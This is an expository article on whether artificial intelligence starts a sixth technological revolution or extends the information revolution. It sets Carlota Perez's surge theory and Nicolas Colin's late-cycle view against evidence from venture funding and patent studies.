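# Is AI a new techno-economic paradigm or the late phase of the information revolution?

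## Technological revolutions and how economists identify them

Economic historians use the term "technological revolution" for a cluster of linked technologies, products, industries and infrastructure that transforms a whole economy over several decades. The Industrial Revolution in eighteenth-century Britain is the best-known case. Most scholars in the field also count later ones, centred on railways, steel, the motor car or the computer, though they disagree about how many there have been. Since artificial intelligence (AI) came into general use in the 2020s, they have also disagreed about whether it extends the computing revolution of the 1970s or starts a new one.

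Much of that argument uses the vocabulary of Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan researcher who holds honorary posts at University College London and the University of Sussex. Perez pairs each technological revolution with a "techno-economic paradigm", meaning the best practices, cost assumptions and ways of organising that the revolution spreads through the rest of the economy. Ford's car factories were part of one such revolution, and its paradigm included running government ministries like car companies, with a pyramid of managers and a thick operations manual.

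### From long waves to great surges

The idea of recurring revolutions grew out of the study of prices and output. In 1925 the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev published an analysis of growth rates, prices and other long-run data, and concluded that market economies move in cycles of 40 to 60 years, each with an upswing and a downswing. As Perez and Murray Leach recount in *Technological Revolutions* (2022), this conclusion was dangerous because it implied that capitalism would keep renewing itself, and Stalin's government imprisoned Kondratiev in 1930 and killed him in 1938.

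In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that growth comes from entrepreneurs who bring innovations to market with borrowed money, that innovations arrive in clusters, and that the largest clusters drive the longest cycles. He named these cycles after Kondratiev and dated the first to 1787–1842, the second to 1843–1897 and the third from 1898. Simon Kuznets, who had compiled some of the income statistics Schumpeter used, objected almost at once. He agreed that innovation mattered for growth, but he saw no proof of fifty-year cycles in the figures and no evidence that great innovations cluster.

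Schumpeter's followers have faced that objection ever since. Christopher Freeman, a British economist at the University of Sussex, partly answered it by studying groups of interdependent innovations, which he called technology systems. Perez came to the subject through oil. As she told Lebdioui in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she was working in Venezuela in the mid-1970s, studying why the oil price had jumped from about $2 a barrel to $7.50. She went through the main technologies that had appeared since the motor car and found that they all used oil or electricity or were made of petrochemicals. She noticed that microelectronics were getting cheaper just as oil was getting more expensive, and guessed that cheap chips would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation.

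Freeman and Perez began working together in the 1980s, and at first their dates were close to Schumpeter's. Long-wave dating put the 1920s in a downswing, even though the United States was booming and most of the technologies behind the post-war prosperity were already spreading. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, explains that she resolved this by looking at how far each set of technologies had spread instead of at output. She used the term "great surge of development" for the process, lasting roughly 40 to 60 years, in which one revolution spreads and its paradigm takes hold.

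Perez acknowledges that this gain in realism makes the theory harder to test. A statistician can test long waves against a long data series, whereas a great surge is a historical narrative that a scholar must assemble from many kinds of evidence. There are also only five surges to learn from, and a reviewer of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Perez's 2002 book setting out the scheme, thought it hazardous to draw firm conclusions from a model with more free parameters than observations.

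### What counts as a revolution

Perez defines a technological revolution as a system of technology systems. A technology system forms when a radical innovation, such as television, leads to others, including the manufacture of receivers and studio equipment, new kinds of advertising, and repair shops. Her 2002 book, whose definition Perez (2024) repeats in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, describes a revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" that can disrupt the whole economy and drive a long period of growth. The constellation generally includes a cheap input that every sector can use, new products and processes, and a new infrastructure that cuts the cost of transport or communication.

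Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, names two features that separate a revolution from a random collection of new technologies, however large. Its technology systems must depend strongly on one another, and they are often each other's main customers, as computer makers and chip makers are. It must also be able to transform other industries through the paradigm.

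The cheap input, which Perez calls the key input, does a good deal of work in the scheme. It must meet four conditions:

- it is obviously cheap and getting cheaper;
- supplies look inexhaustible for the foreseeable future;
- it has uses everywhere in the economy;
- it makes capital and labour more powerful and less costly.

An input of this kind changes the costs that firms compare in every investment decision. Once oil was reliably cheap, an engineer choosing between two designs tended to choose the one that used more oil and less labour, and thousands of such choices pushed the economy in the same direction. By these criteria, Perez identifies five revolutions since the 1770s.

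| Start | Revolution and core country | Founding event | Cheap key input | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Industrial Revolution (Britain) | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford | Water power | Canals, waterways, turnpike roads |
| 1829 | Steam and railways (Britain) | Test of the *Rocket* steam engine for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Coal | Railways, telegraph, national postal service, great ports |
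| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering (United States and Germany) | Andrew Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Transcontinental railways, steel steamships, worldwide telegraph, electrical networks |
| 1908 | Oil, the automobile and mass production (United States) | The first Model T leaves Ford's plant in Detroit | Oil | Roads, airports, oil pipelines, electricity in every home |
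| 1971 | Information and telecommunications (United States) | Intel announces its microprocessor in Santa Clara | Microprocessors | Digital telecommunications, the internet |

Each founding event showed entrepreneurs that a new range of profitable things had become possible, but none affected national statistics at the time. Perez treats the years as approximate. In her 2024 essay she starts mass production in 1913, with Ford's moving assembly line, and elsewhere in 1908. The intervals between founding events also vary, at 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. The 33-year interval reflects a long overlap, since the steel age was still prospering in Europe when the Model T appeared. The information and communications technology (ICT) revolution has now lasted 55 years.

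Other scholars divide the same history differently. Robert Gordon, an American economist who studies growth, counts three industrial revolutions, with the third beginning around 1970. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, counts four and places AI and robotics in the last. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write about digital technology, count only two "machine ages", the first extending physical power and the second mental power. Perez and Murray Leach argue that none of these schemes is correct or incorrect, because each author is answering their own question. That is fair for the counts, but historical evidence can support or undermine Perez's further claim that every revolution passes through the same sequence of phases.

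### Financial capital and production capital

The sequence depends on two groups with money to invest, which Perez calls production capital and financial capital. Production capital means the firms that make and sell things. Their wealth is tied up in equipment, trained staff, suppliers and know-how, so they plan for the long term and find it hard to leave a line of business even when its prospects fade. Financial capital means the banks, funds and individual investors who hold wealth they can move easily and look for the best return on it, often a quick one. An investor who loses faith in steamships can sell the shares the same day, while a shipyard would need years to change its business.

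In *Finance and technical change*, Perez (2004) uses this difference to explain why new technologies need financiers at the start and why the same financiers later become a problem. Established firms rarely champion technologies that threaten their own products. Financial capital is not tied to existing products, so it funds the newcomers and leads the first half of the surge, which Perez calls the installation period. That half ends in a crash, and the crisis and institutional reforms that follow make up the turning point. Production capital then leads the second half, the deployment period, when firms put the new infrastructure to general use. The installation and deployment periods each last roughly 20 to 30 years.

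### Mass production from the Model T to the 1970s

Perez divides installation into two phases, irruption and frenzy, and deployment into two more, synergy and maturity. The age of mass production, a recent and familiar example, went through all four.

*Irruption.* The Model T of 1908 entered an economy dominated by steel, coal and railways. Its most powerful financier, J.P. Morgan, turned Henry Ford away because he thought cars were toys for the rich. Morgan had backed Thomas Edison's electrical ventures thirty years earlier, and Perez cites his refusal of Ford as an example of how success in one paradigm blinds people to the next. New firms in this phase get their money from family, friends and the occasional gambler. They also develop methods that others later copy. Ford's assembly line cut the labour needed for each car, and he more than doubled the average wage while promising cars cheap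 enough for his workers to buy.

*Frenzy.* By the 1920s the profits were obvious, and investors poured money into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity. In this phase share prices stop reflecting what companies can produce. Assembly lines and farm machinery destroyed jobs on a large scale, and the share of American income going to the top 1 per cent of taxpayers rose towards a quarter. Despite the waste, the frenzy left behind roads, power lines and a generation of managers who took the new methods for granted. Earlier surges had similar frenzies, in British canals in the 1790s and in railways in the 1840s, and the internet boom of the 1990s also fits the description.

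The turning point began with the crash of 1929. In Perez's chronology it lasted until 1933 in Europe and until 1943 in the United States, longer than in any of the three earlier surges. The one after the railway mania took only about two years. Slumps of this kind expose the damage of the boom years and create pressure for new rules. Governments restrained finance and began to support demand. Their reforms included unemployment insurance, subsidised mortgages, higher taxes and, after the war, an international monetary system. Perez does not think this outcome was inevitable. Hitler, Stalin and the Keynesian democracies all adopted mass production but took it in very different directions.

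*Synergy.* After the Second World War, production capital led, with state support. Suburban households needed refrigerators, washing machines and cars, and each purchase made the next one easier. A home that already had electric lighting, for example, could run a vacuum cleaner without further spending on wiring. The building industry was old, but it became indispensable because each new suburb enlarged the market for the revolution's core products. Blue-collar workers in the rich countries now had a standard of living that would have seemed out of reach to the unemployed of 1932. Perez calls such periods golden ages.

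The mass-production paradigm entered its maturity phase in the 1960s, as opportunities for profitable new products began to run out. The last new household appliances were the electric can-opener and the electric carving knife. Late products also reached their markets faster and so had less time to earn high profits. Air conditioning, from 1954, took 24 years to reach 90 per cent of American-made cars, while radial tyres, from 1970, took fewer than eight. Established businesses still made profits but had fewer good uses for them, so investors lent heavily to developing countries or looked for unfamiliar ideas at home. One of those ideas was the semiconductor, which had existed for years but had been used mainly in portable radios and hearing aids, where the mass-production economy had a use for it. The microprocessor arrived in 1971, and the inflation and unemployment of the following decade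 marked the exhaustion of the old paradigm while the next one was already being installed.

The ICT surge has been slower to reach its second half. It has had two large crashes, in 2000 and 2008. Perez and Murray Leach still placed the world in the turning point in the spring of 2022, and their chart has no end date for it. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who has known Perez since 2005, has occasionally asked her when deployment would begin, and she has consistently answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened.

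### General-purpose technologies

Economists who have never used Perez's scheme often discuss AI using the concept of a "general-purpose technology", which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1995 with the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. They gave three criteria for such a technology. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it; it has great scope for improvement over time; and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology raises the payoff to invention in the sectors that use it, and those inventions in turn widen its market.

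The electric motor illustrates the last criterion. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept the old shafts and belts gained little. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. That rearrangement was itself an invention, and nobody had reason to make it before electric motors became good and cheap.

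These criteria apply to one technology at a time and do not require a whole constellation of industries, so a technology can pass all of them and still fall short of a revolution in Perez's sense. Her own favourite example is plastics. Synthetic materials were used in nearly every industry, from textiles to construction. Chemists kept producing new ones, including nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber, and packaging firms, clothing makers and builders redesigned their products to use them. Plastics are therefore a strong candidate by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's tests. For Perez, however, they were a "revolutionary technology" that appeared midway through the age of mass production and blended into it, drawing on its oil and selling into its markets.

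The two approaches treat electricity differently. The electric motor is one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's defining examples of a general-purpose technology. Perez puts electricity inside the steel age, as a branch of heavy engineering, because she argues that generators and long-distance cables could not have existed without cheap steel. However, Perez and Murray Leach define a revolutionary technology as a major innovation with many uses across many sectors, which comes close to the general-purpose idea, and they treat general-purpose technologies as components of each revolution.

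Two people may agree that AI is pervasive, improving and leading to new inventions, yet disagree about whether it is a technological revolution, because they differ over whether AI has, or will soon have, its own key input, infrastructure and organising logic. Evidence that many industries use AI will not settle this disagreement, since both already accept that AI is pervasive.

A technology's role can change over time, which makes it harder for people at the time to classify it. Bessemer steel first improved the railways in the 1860s, allowing stronger rails and faster engines, and Perez classes it as a revolutionary technology within the railway surge. Further innovations then cut its price until steel became the key input of the following revolution. An observer in 1865 would have had good reason to class steel as a railway technology, but would have missed its more important later role.

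### Productivity, takeoff and alignment

Economists look for the effects of a new technology mainly in productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that remains after one subtracts the contributions of additional labour and additional capital, each weighted by its share of national income. If *α* is capital's share, then

growth in total factor productivity = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × labour growth.

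If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, the capital stock by 4 per cent and hours of work by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of national income, then labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent and total factor productivity by 1 per cent. During an investment boom, labour productivity can rise without a matching rise in total factor productivity, simply because each worker has more equipment.

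Two more terms come from AI research. "Takeoff speed" can mean how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or how quickly the economy changes as a result. These speeds can differ, because companies may take decades to adopt an ability that a laboratory develops in a year. "Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The time available for it depends largely on how fast the systems' abilities grow.

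Positions on AI's place in history fall into three groups. The late-phase reading, which Perez herself holds, is that AI belongs to the ICT revolution that began in 1971. The new-paradigm reading is that AI begins a sixth technological revolution comparable to the earlier five. The break-in-pattern reading is that AI ends the series because machines take over innovation.

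## The case that AI belongs to the information revolution

The late-phase view draws most on an essay that Perez published in March 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then many people were calling AI the next technological revolution. Perez replied by distinguishing a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She considers AI revolutionary because she expects it to transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. But she argues that no single technology, however powerful, can drive decades of growth.

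### AI as a third leap

Perez divides the ICT revolution into stages, starting with microprocessors, computers and software. The next stage began in the 1990s, when the American government handed the internet over to private companies, and innovation and globalisation both sped up. AI, she writes, "may plausibly evolve as a third leap", together with robotics and the internet of things (sensors and connected devices in cars, homes and factories).

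She places AI in the information revolution mainly because it needs the internet, which needs powerful microprocessors and computers. She adds that all of these technologies mechanise mental work.

Perez thinks government policy should depend on whether AI is a new revolution or part of the information revolution. Governments usually intervene little during a revolution's installation phase, so if AI opened a new one, there would be precedent for leaving it alone. If it belongs to a revolution more than fifty years old, governments are late to act, and Perez wants them to subsidise green investment, regulate platforms and reconnect finance with the real economy. Perez and Murray Leach accept that how scholars divide up history affects the policies they recommend. A sceptic might suspect that a preference for an active state influenced how they divided it, so the argument depends heavily on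 the historical cases.

### Plastics, electricity and steel

Perez's closest parallel for AI is plastics, which she counts as part of the age of mass production even though they spread to nearly every industry. Plastics lowered the cost of packaging and encouraged people to throw things away. They also made many skills useless and ruined the economies of several countries that had exported natural materials. If Perez is right about plastics, AI could destroy jobs on a very large scale without being a new revolution.

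People at the time had better reason to see electricity as a revolution. Plants grew larger and ran more reliably, and electric trams let cities spread. Architects could design skyscrapers once electricity and strong steel cables had replaced hydraulics. Perez concedes that this "certainly looked like a revolution", but she places electricity within the steel age. Economists who treat electricity as a separate revolution would draw the opposite lesson, that AI is a new revolution too.

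Steel, by contrast, began as an improvement to the railways and became the key input of the next revolution. Early computers similarly served the mass-production economy of the 1950s and 1960s, and became central to a new revolution only after the microprocessor arrived.

A revolutionary technology can therefore become part of the current revolution, as plastics did, or be a forerunner of the next, as steel did. Perez is sure that AI will become part of the digital revolution, but she does not rule out that it may also be a forerunner. AI could lay the groundwork for breakthroughs in biotechnology and nanotechnology, and she can imagine a sixth revolution that combines AI with biotechnology and new materials.

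Given this concession, someone who expects AI to be central to a sixth revolution starting in the 2030s disagrees with Perez about little except the date. We also can't tell from the analogies to steel and plastics which role AI will play, because both materials were versatile and spread quickly through existing industries in their early years.

### Late-cycle investment theory

Nicolas Colin, a former French Treasury official who co-founded a European start-up accelerator, also places AI within the information revolution, but he reasons as an investor. His essay *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, published in the summer of 2025, applies Perez's phases to today's markets. He argues that the ICT revolution, which he calls the age of computing and networks, has reached maturity.

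Colin said on Kofinas's podcast *Hidden Forces* (2025) that venture capitalists tend to see technology as a series of waves, from open-source software and cloud computing to crypto and now AI, and to start their thinking over with each one. He sees continuity, with computing and networks growing every year and engineers finding better ways to combine them.

Andrew Curry, who had been wondering the same thing because he could not see a business model behind America's investment in AI, took up the theory in Just Two Things' *AI might be the end of the digital wave* (2025). He quotes the three indicators that Colin relies on:

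- Start-up funding collapsed in 2022, and Colin thinks the change may be structural. Following the investor Jerry Neumann, he argues that start-ups live on uncertainty. A small firm can win while large firms cannot tell whether its idea is any good, but once good ideas are obvious, rich companies pursue them too.
- The AI breakthrough came from rich organisations. Microsoft's computing power stood behind ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Amazon responded by spending billions of dollars.
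- Digital technology has reached most of the sectors where it can plausibly work. Colin suggests that those left over, such as health care delivery, education, construction and government services, may mark the natural limits of the paradigm.

Colin also argues that ChatGPT cannot have been a radical innovation, because radical innovations take time to understand. People understood ChatGPT as soon as they tried it, and the big technology companies had similar models within about three months. Perez's work gives this argument some support, since she found that products arriving late in a technology system reach their market faster. However, any product that people can open in a browser they already have is likely to be adopted quickly. Quick adoption is evidence that AI uses the ICT revolution's infrastructure, but it does not show how much change AI will bring.

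Two further observations have the same weakness. Curry reports Colin's point that earlier revolutions began with an event whose importance people saw only afterwards, whereas the launch of ChatGPT was almost choreographed. Investment also tends to be patchy at the start of a surge, whereas spending on AI is enormous. Both comparisons depend on ChatGPT being the founding event. A later historian might choose something less conspicuous, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Publicity and heavy spending five years later would then be less surprising.

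### The comparison with lean production

Colin prefers to compare AI to lean production, the system Toyota developed in Japan. Toyota's factories kept few parts in stock and dealt with defects as they appeared. Western manufacturers adopted these methods from the 1970s onward, and Colin says the methods revived industry and kept mass production dominant for decades. He expects AI to do the same for computing.

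The parallel is imperfect. By Colin's own dates, lean production became the general standard in the 1980s and 1990s, when firms were already installing the infrastructure of the ICT revolution. A historian could reasonably count lean production as one of the new paradigm's early organisational methods, which would make it a poor example of an old paradigm's last improvement.

Curry instead compares AI to the roads built during a stage he calls "late deployment". Britain was still building motorways and ring roads in the early 1970s, after the microprocessor had appeared. Those roads made possible long-distance logistics, large out-of-town shops and business parks at the edges of towns. These changed daily life, but they did so by embedding the car more deeply in a society that already had it. Curry thinks AI is embedding computing in the same way.

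He concludes that late-stage technologies earn normal returns, so investors who expect increasing returns will be disappointed. He also concludes that China's approach, which concentrates on industrial applications and cheaper open models, suits this stage better than the American race to build human-level AI.

As evidence, he notes that Google's users dislike the AI tools in its search results, much as residents campaigned against ring roads, and he cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of people would pay for AI voluntarily. In a later restatement, summarised in daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave*, he adds falling profit margins at companies such as Notion, which sells software for notes and documents. The survey is a weak guide to demand because businesses also buy AI, and a small share of a very large public can still bring in a lot of money.

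### Start-up funding and new firms since 2022

Later figures contradict Colin's claim about start-up funding, at least for the total. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts venture funding in 2025 at its highest since 2021. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reports $330.9 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, up from $128.6 billion the quarter before and well above the $210.8 billion of the previous record quarter, at the end of 2021.

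The distribution of that money fits his argument better. Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026) breaks down the first-quarter total of $300 billion reported by the data company Crunchbase. AI companies received $242 billion, and four companies alone received $188 billion. The rest of the market raised $112 billion, still more than the $97 billion that Crunchbase recorded for the entire market in the third quarter of 2025, as given in Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025).

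Start-ups outside AI, however, received only $58 billion in the first quarter of 2026. They had received about $52 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when 46 per cent of the money went to AI, so the boom did little for them. Their $58 billion is just over a quarter of KPMG's 2021 record for the whole market, although the two firms count differently and some of the 2021 money also went to AI. Ordinary software companies still face the shortage that Colin described.

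Venture funding was already concentrated before 2026. Foley's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025) cites figures from the research firm CB Insights, in which AI start-ups had taken 51 per cent of the year's funding so far but made only 23 per cent of the third quarter's deals. Bain's estimate for the whole of 2025 is much lower, at just over a quarter of funding, up from 7 per cent in 2023. The gap probably reflects different definitions of an AI company, so AI's exact share is uncertain, but all these sources agree on the direction.

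OpenAI, founded in 2015, and its rival Anthropic, founded in 2021, are young companies rather than long-established incumbents, though neither had a modest start. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with annualized revenue of $14 billion. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $20 billion.

Colin says that in the maturity phase the winners have already secured their positions and simply enjoy them. He compares today's seven largest technology stocks with the Nifty Fifty, the fifty or so American companies that investors treated as safe investments around 1970. Two newcomers have grown to this size very quickly, which does not fit that picture well. But he is right that they needed enormous amounts of other people's capital and computing power. Established firms rarely champion technologies that threaten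 them, so Microsoft's early backing of OpenAI suggests that it saw AI as an extension of its own business.

Saturation is the hardest of the three to check, partly because Colin describes it in two incompatible ways. In one article, he suggests that health care, education and construction may be natural limits of computing. In another, he says AI brings computing into "previously untouchable sectors" and completes its spread through the physical economy. If AI does open those sectors, they were untapped markets rather than limits, and the ICT revolution may have a lot of growth left.

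Investors are at least not avoiding the health sector. Chauhan (2025) reported in *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* that health care and biotechnology companies raised $15.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. But biotechnology funding often pays for drug development, which has little to do with how hospitals work, so the figure is weak evidence here.

### A golden age ahead or behind

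Colin and Perez both place AI within the information revolution but disagree about how far that revolution has progressed. In a 2019 post that the technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced, Perez wrote, "I see the present as the 1930s", and added that the ICT revolution had been through two frenzies but had not yet had a golden age. Colin thinks the equivalent of the golden age has already passed. He places the synergy phase in the 2010s, when a few companies used software better than their competitors and took over their markets, and he compares the present with the 1970s.

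| | Perez | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ICT revolution stands | At its turning point, as in the 1930s | In maturity, as in the 1970s |
| What AI adds | A third leap, after microprocessors and the internet | A gain in efficiency, like lean production |
| The coming decades | A golden age, if governments reform finance and steer investment | 20 to 30 years of growth, mainly from trade and finance |
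| The next revolution | Perhaps AI combined with biotechnology and new materials | Probably programmable electricity grids, led by China |

Perez's dating requires an unusually long installation period, which she has explained in several ways. In a 2017 discussion, recounted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), she said that people now live longer and the older generation has been slower to hand power to those who grew up with digital technology. In a 2022 article she gave six reasons, three about the nature of the revolution and three about its context, and in her *Articles and Blogs* list she singles out China and the separation of global finance from production.

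Colin calls his forecast of the next revolution a hunch. It dates from a visit to New York in May 2025, when the China analyst Arthur Kroeber told him that China had just overtaken France in the share of final energy use that comes from electricity. France had long led the large countries because of its nuclear plants. A grid that takes in power from many solar and wind sites needs a lot of software to stay in balance, and Colin expects this programmable grid to become a platform for uses nobody has thought of yet. He thinks the hard and important work now is electrifying the economy, and that the United States risks missing it while it builds AI models and defends its financial power.

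It is hard to tell from current events which of them has the date right. Kofinas suggested to Colin that inequality and political unrest looked more like signs of the turning point than of maturity. Colin answered that the dominant companies were now clearly identifiable. But Perez regards new giant monopolies, along with populism, as typical of the turning point, so we cannot tell from the size of Google or Microsoft whether the present resembles the 1930s or the 1970s.

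Living standards and institutions are a better test, because the synergy phase in Perez's scheme is when new institutions spread the gains widely. Colin says that the 2008 financial crisis destroyed the old social contract between employers and workers, and that a new one, probably centred on housing and on people in insecure work, has yet to emerge. In the scheme, maturity comes after the gains have spread, so Perez's date fits better, though one could also conclude that the ICT revolution does not follow the scheme.

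### Does dependence settle the matter?

The main argument for the late-phase reading is that AI depends on the internet and microprocessors, and neither date affects it. The premise is true, since developers train their models largely on text from the web, run them on advanced chips and deliver them online.

But every revolution after the first depended on earlier industries. Ford could not have built the Model T without steel, and Intel could not have made its microprocessor without reliable electricity and the semiconductor industry that mass production had fostered. If a technology always belonged to the revolution that supplied its parts, the car would belong to the age of steel and the microprocessor to mass production. Perez places electricity in the age of steel because it needed cheap steel, but she gives the car its own revolution even though it needed cheap steel too.

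The best reply is that dependence matters only when technologies also share a cheap input and a way of organising work. The car used steel, but it spread because oil was cheap, and factories reorganised around the assembly line. The microprocessor used electricity, but its main novelty was to make handling information cheap. On this argument, AI has brought no comparable change of input. Its developers, like the makers of personal computers, exploit the falling cost of computing and buy from the same industry.

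Perez gives a fuller version of the test in her 2009 paper, listing five ways the technologies of one revolution are connected. They draw on the same areas of knowledge, need similar skills, share suppliers and distributors, provide markets for one another, and fit into the same patterns of use, so that learning to use one makes the next easier to learn.

AI fits most of this list. It shares its suppliers with the rest of computing, its developers are major customers for chips and data centres, and anyone who could use a messaging app could use a chatbot. It fits less well on knowledge and skills, because developers train an AI model on examples instead of writing explicit instructions as they would for ordinary software, and they often cannot explain how the model reaches a particular answer.

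The reply is most open to challenge on the organisation of work. ICT replaced much of Ford's managerial pyramid with flatter networks of teams and suppliers. If companies merely give each employee an AI assistant, that arrangement survives. But Colin himself expects an economy in which enormous numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, trade with one another. He thinks today's financial system, with its many separate ledgers, could not keep up, and that assets would have to carry their own trading rules in digital form. He sees this as finance catching up with computing and networks. However, the change goes well beyond the efficiency gain of lean production, and others could see it as the organising logic of a new paradigm.

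AI's dependence on computing, the key input of the information revolution, does not rule out a new paradigm. Steelmakers needed large quantities of coal, the key input of the railway age, yet steel became the key input of the next revolution. AI could do the same if the price of the work it does, and no longer just the price of computing, came to guide investment decisions as the price of oil once did.

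## The case that AI begins a new technological revolution

Those who see AI as a new paradigm expect machine cognition to become a key input, as steel did. Machine cognition means the judgements, text and code that a trained system produces without anyone specifying them in advance. They think cheap computing drove the revolution that began in 1971 and cheap machine cognition will drive the next one.

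### Machine cognition as a cheap input

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that a person wrote. A payroll program works because someone knew the tax rules and could write them down. Much paid work depends on judgments that people can't spell out as rules. An insurance assessor can often tell that a claim looks wrong without being able to list the signs, so for decades programmers couldn't automate that job, however fast computers became.

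Developers of machine-learning systems instead collect examples and let a training procedure adjust a very large number of numerical settings until the system's output matches them, so nobody writes the resulting rules. A large language model learns this way to predict the next word in a text, and after further training it can draft a contract or repair a program that its developers never saw. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these technologies by their core capability: computers compute, the internet manages information, and AI makes predictions.

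Before machine learning, cheaper computing lowered the cost only of tasks that somebody could specify. The cost of a judgement still depended on the wage of the person making it. If a machine can supply the judgement, the cost no longer depends on wages, and firms have a new price to consider. An insurer might have every claim checked twice, or answer letters it used to ignore.

In an early study, *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored 18,156 tasks from an American catalogue of occupations for how well machine learning could do them. Their results suggested that machine learning would affect different occupations from earlier waves of automation. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few consisted entirely of them, and firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Such redesign would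 fit Perez's scheme, in which a new input brings a new way of organising work.

An investor's blog post, *Understanding Technological Revolutions* by michaelburnett3 (2026), adds a sixth surge to Perez's sequence, with intelligence as the cheap input after coal, steel, oil and microelectronics. The blogger acknowledges that this is a personal extension and not Perez's view.

Machine cognition meets three of Perez's four conditions for a key input fairly easily: it is getting cheaper, it has uses in nearly every sector, and it can make workers and equipment more productive. The fourth condition, that supplies look inexhaustible, is harder to meet. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and power to run. Li Xunlei, chief economist of the Chinese brokerage Zhongtai Securities, lists computing power, electricity and data among the present bottlenecks in *AI科技革命是一轮长达50年的大周期*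 ("The AI revolution is a great cycle lasting 50 years", 2026). He estimates that AI data centres will use about 10 per cent of all electricity by 2035.

### Patents from 2000 to 2016

Damioli and colleagues tested whether AI was moving away from the ICT paradigm it grew out of. They searched the titles and abstracts in the European Patent Office's worldwide database for AI keywords, and counted patent families, which group all filings for the same invention. They matched the applicants to a company database to find their industry, age and size. Their sample contains 23,915 companies, universities and other bodies that applied for at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. Together these applicants filed 101,594 AI families and about 6.5 million others.

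The researchers looked for changes that had accompanied new paradigms in the past. If AI is a new paradigm, invention should spread beyond the old paradigm's core industries, newcomers should displace established leaders, and AI should prompt inventions in other fields.

| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent families filed per year | 2,372 (2000) | 14,205 (2016) |
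| Share filed by core ICT industries | about 50% | about 35% |
| Share filed by other service industries | about 12% | 36% |
| Share filed by the year's top 50 applicants | about 50% | below 30% |
| Correlation between applicants' ranks in successive years | about 0.3 | below 0.1 |
| Share of applicants filing their first AI patent | just above 55% (2006) | almost 70% |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |

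Between 2000–2005 and 2011–2016, AI patent families rose by 276 per cent, while the same applicants' other patents rose by only 15 per cent. The core ICT industries lost share only because computer and electronics manufacturers did, as information services stayed at around 11 per cent. The education sector's share rose from 3 to 8 per cent, research and professional services from 7 to 11 per cent, and trade from 3 to 6 per cent.

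The rank correlation measures how closely the order of applicants matches the previous year's, with 1 meaning no change. It stayed near 0.85 for the same applicants' other patents, so the reshuffling was specific to AI. Applicants founded since 2000 filed 55 per cent of AI families in 2016 but 25 per cent of other families.

One study tested whether AI led to further inventions by tracking 10,624 applicants that filed their first AI patent between 2003 and 2013. On average, they filed 24.4 non-AI patent families in the three years before that patent and 43.6 in the three years after, a rise of 79 per cent. The typical three-year rise in the full sample was 5.9 per cent. About four-fifths of the extra patents came from the 10 per cent of applicants that had already patented the most.

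The working paper concluded that AI "may indeed generate a paradigmatic shift". The version published in *Structural Change and Economic Dynamics*, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), adds "or, at least, a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". This addition weakens the claim considerably, because Perez also expects AI to bring a major transformation within that paradigm.

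The results on acceleration and industry are the most convincing, although part of the shift to services comes from universities and research bodies inventing AI rather than ordinary businesses using it. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because it has no control group, as the researchers admit, and because a company expanding its laboratories will probably file more patents of every kind, including its first in AI.

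The share of the top 50 applicants fell partly because the number of applicants grew. Fifty applicants were about 6 per cent of the 804 that filed in 2000 but less than 1 per cent of the 5,531 that filed in 2016, so their share would tend to fall even if patents remained just as unevenly distributed. The company database also under-represents American applicants, which matters because several of the largest AI companies are American.

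### Patents in the age of language models

The data end in 2016, a year before the transformer and six years before ChatGPT, so they cover the spread of earlier machine learning and provide no direct evidence about the systems that prompted the present debate. Later patent studies repeat parts of the test.

The acceleration has continued. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports 18,862 new patent families in generative AI in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, together more than in the whole previous decade. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the increase from 2024 to 2025, with almost 3,000 families that it filed in 2023.

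AI has also continued to spread across industries. The 25 largest owners of generative AI patents now include two Chinese electricity grid companies, the insurer Ping An and the German engineering firm Bosch. State Grid, the larger of the two grid companies, published 853 of its 1,144 patent families in 2024 and 2025, for uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Patents may understate the spread, since a firm can sell an AI product without inventing the technology behind it. According to *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026), more Italian firms have AI trademarks than AI patents, and the firms with trademarks are spread more widely across industries.

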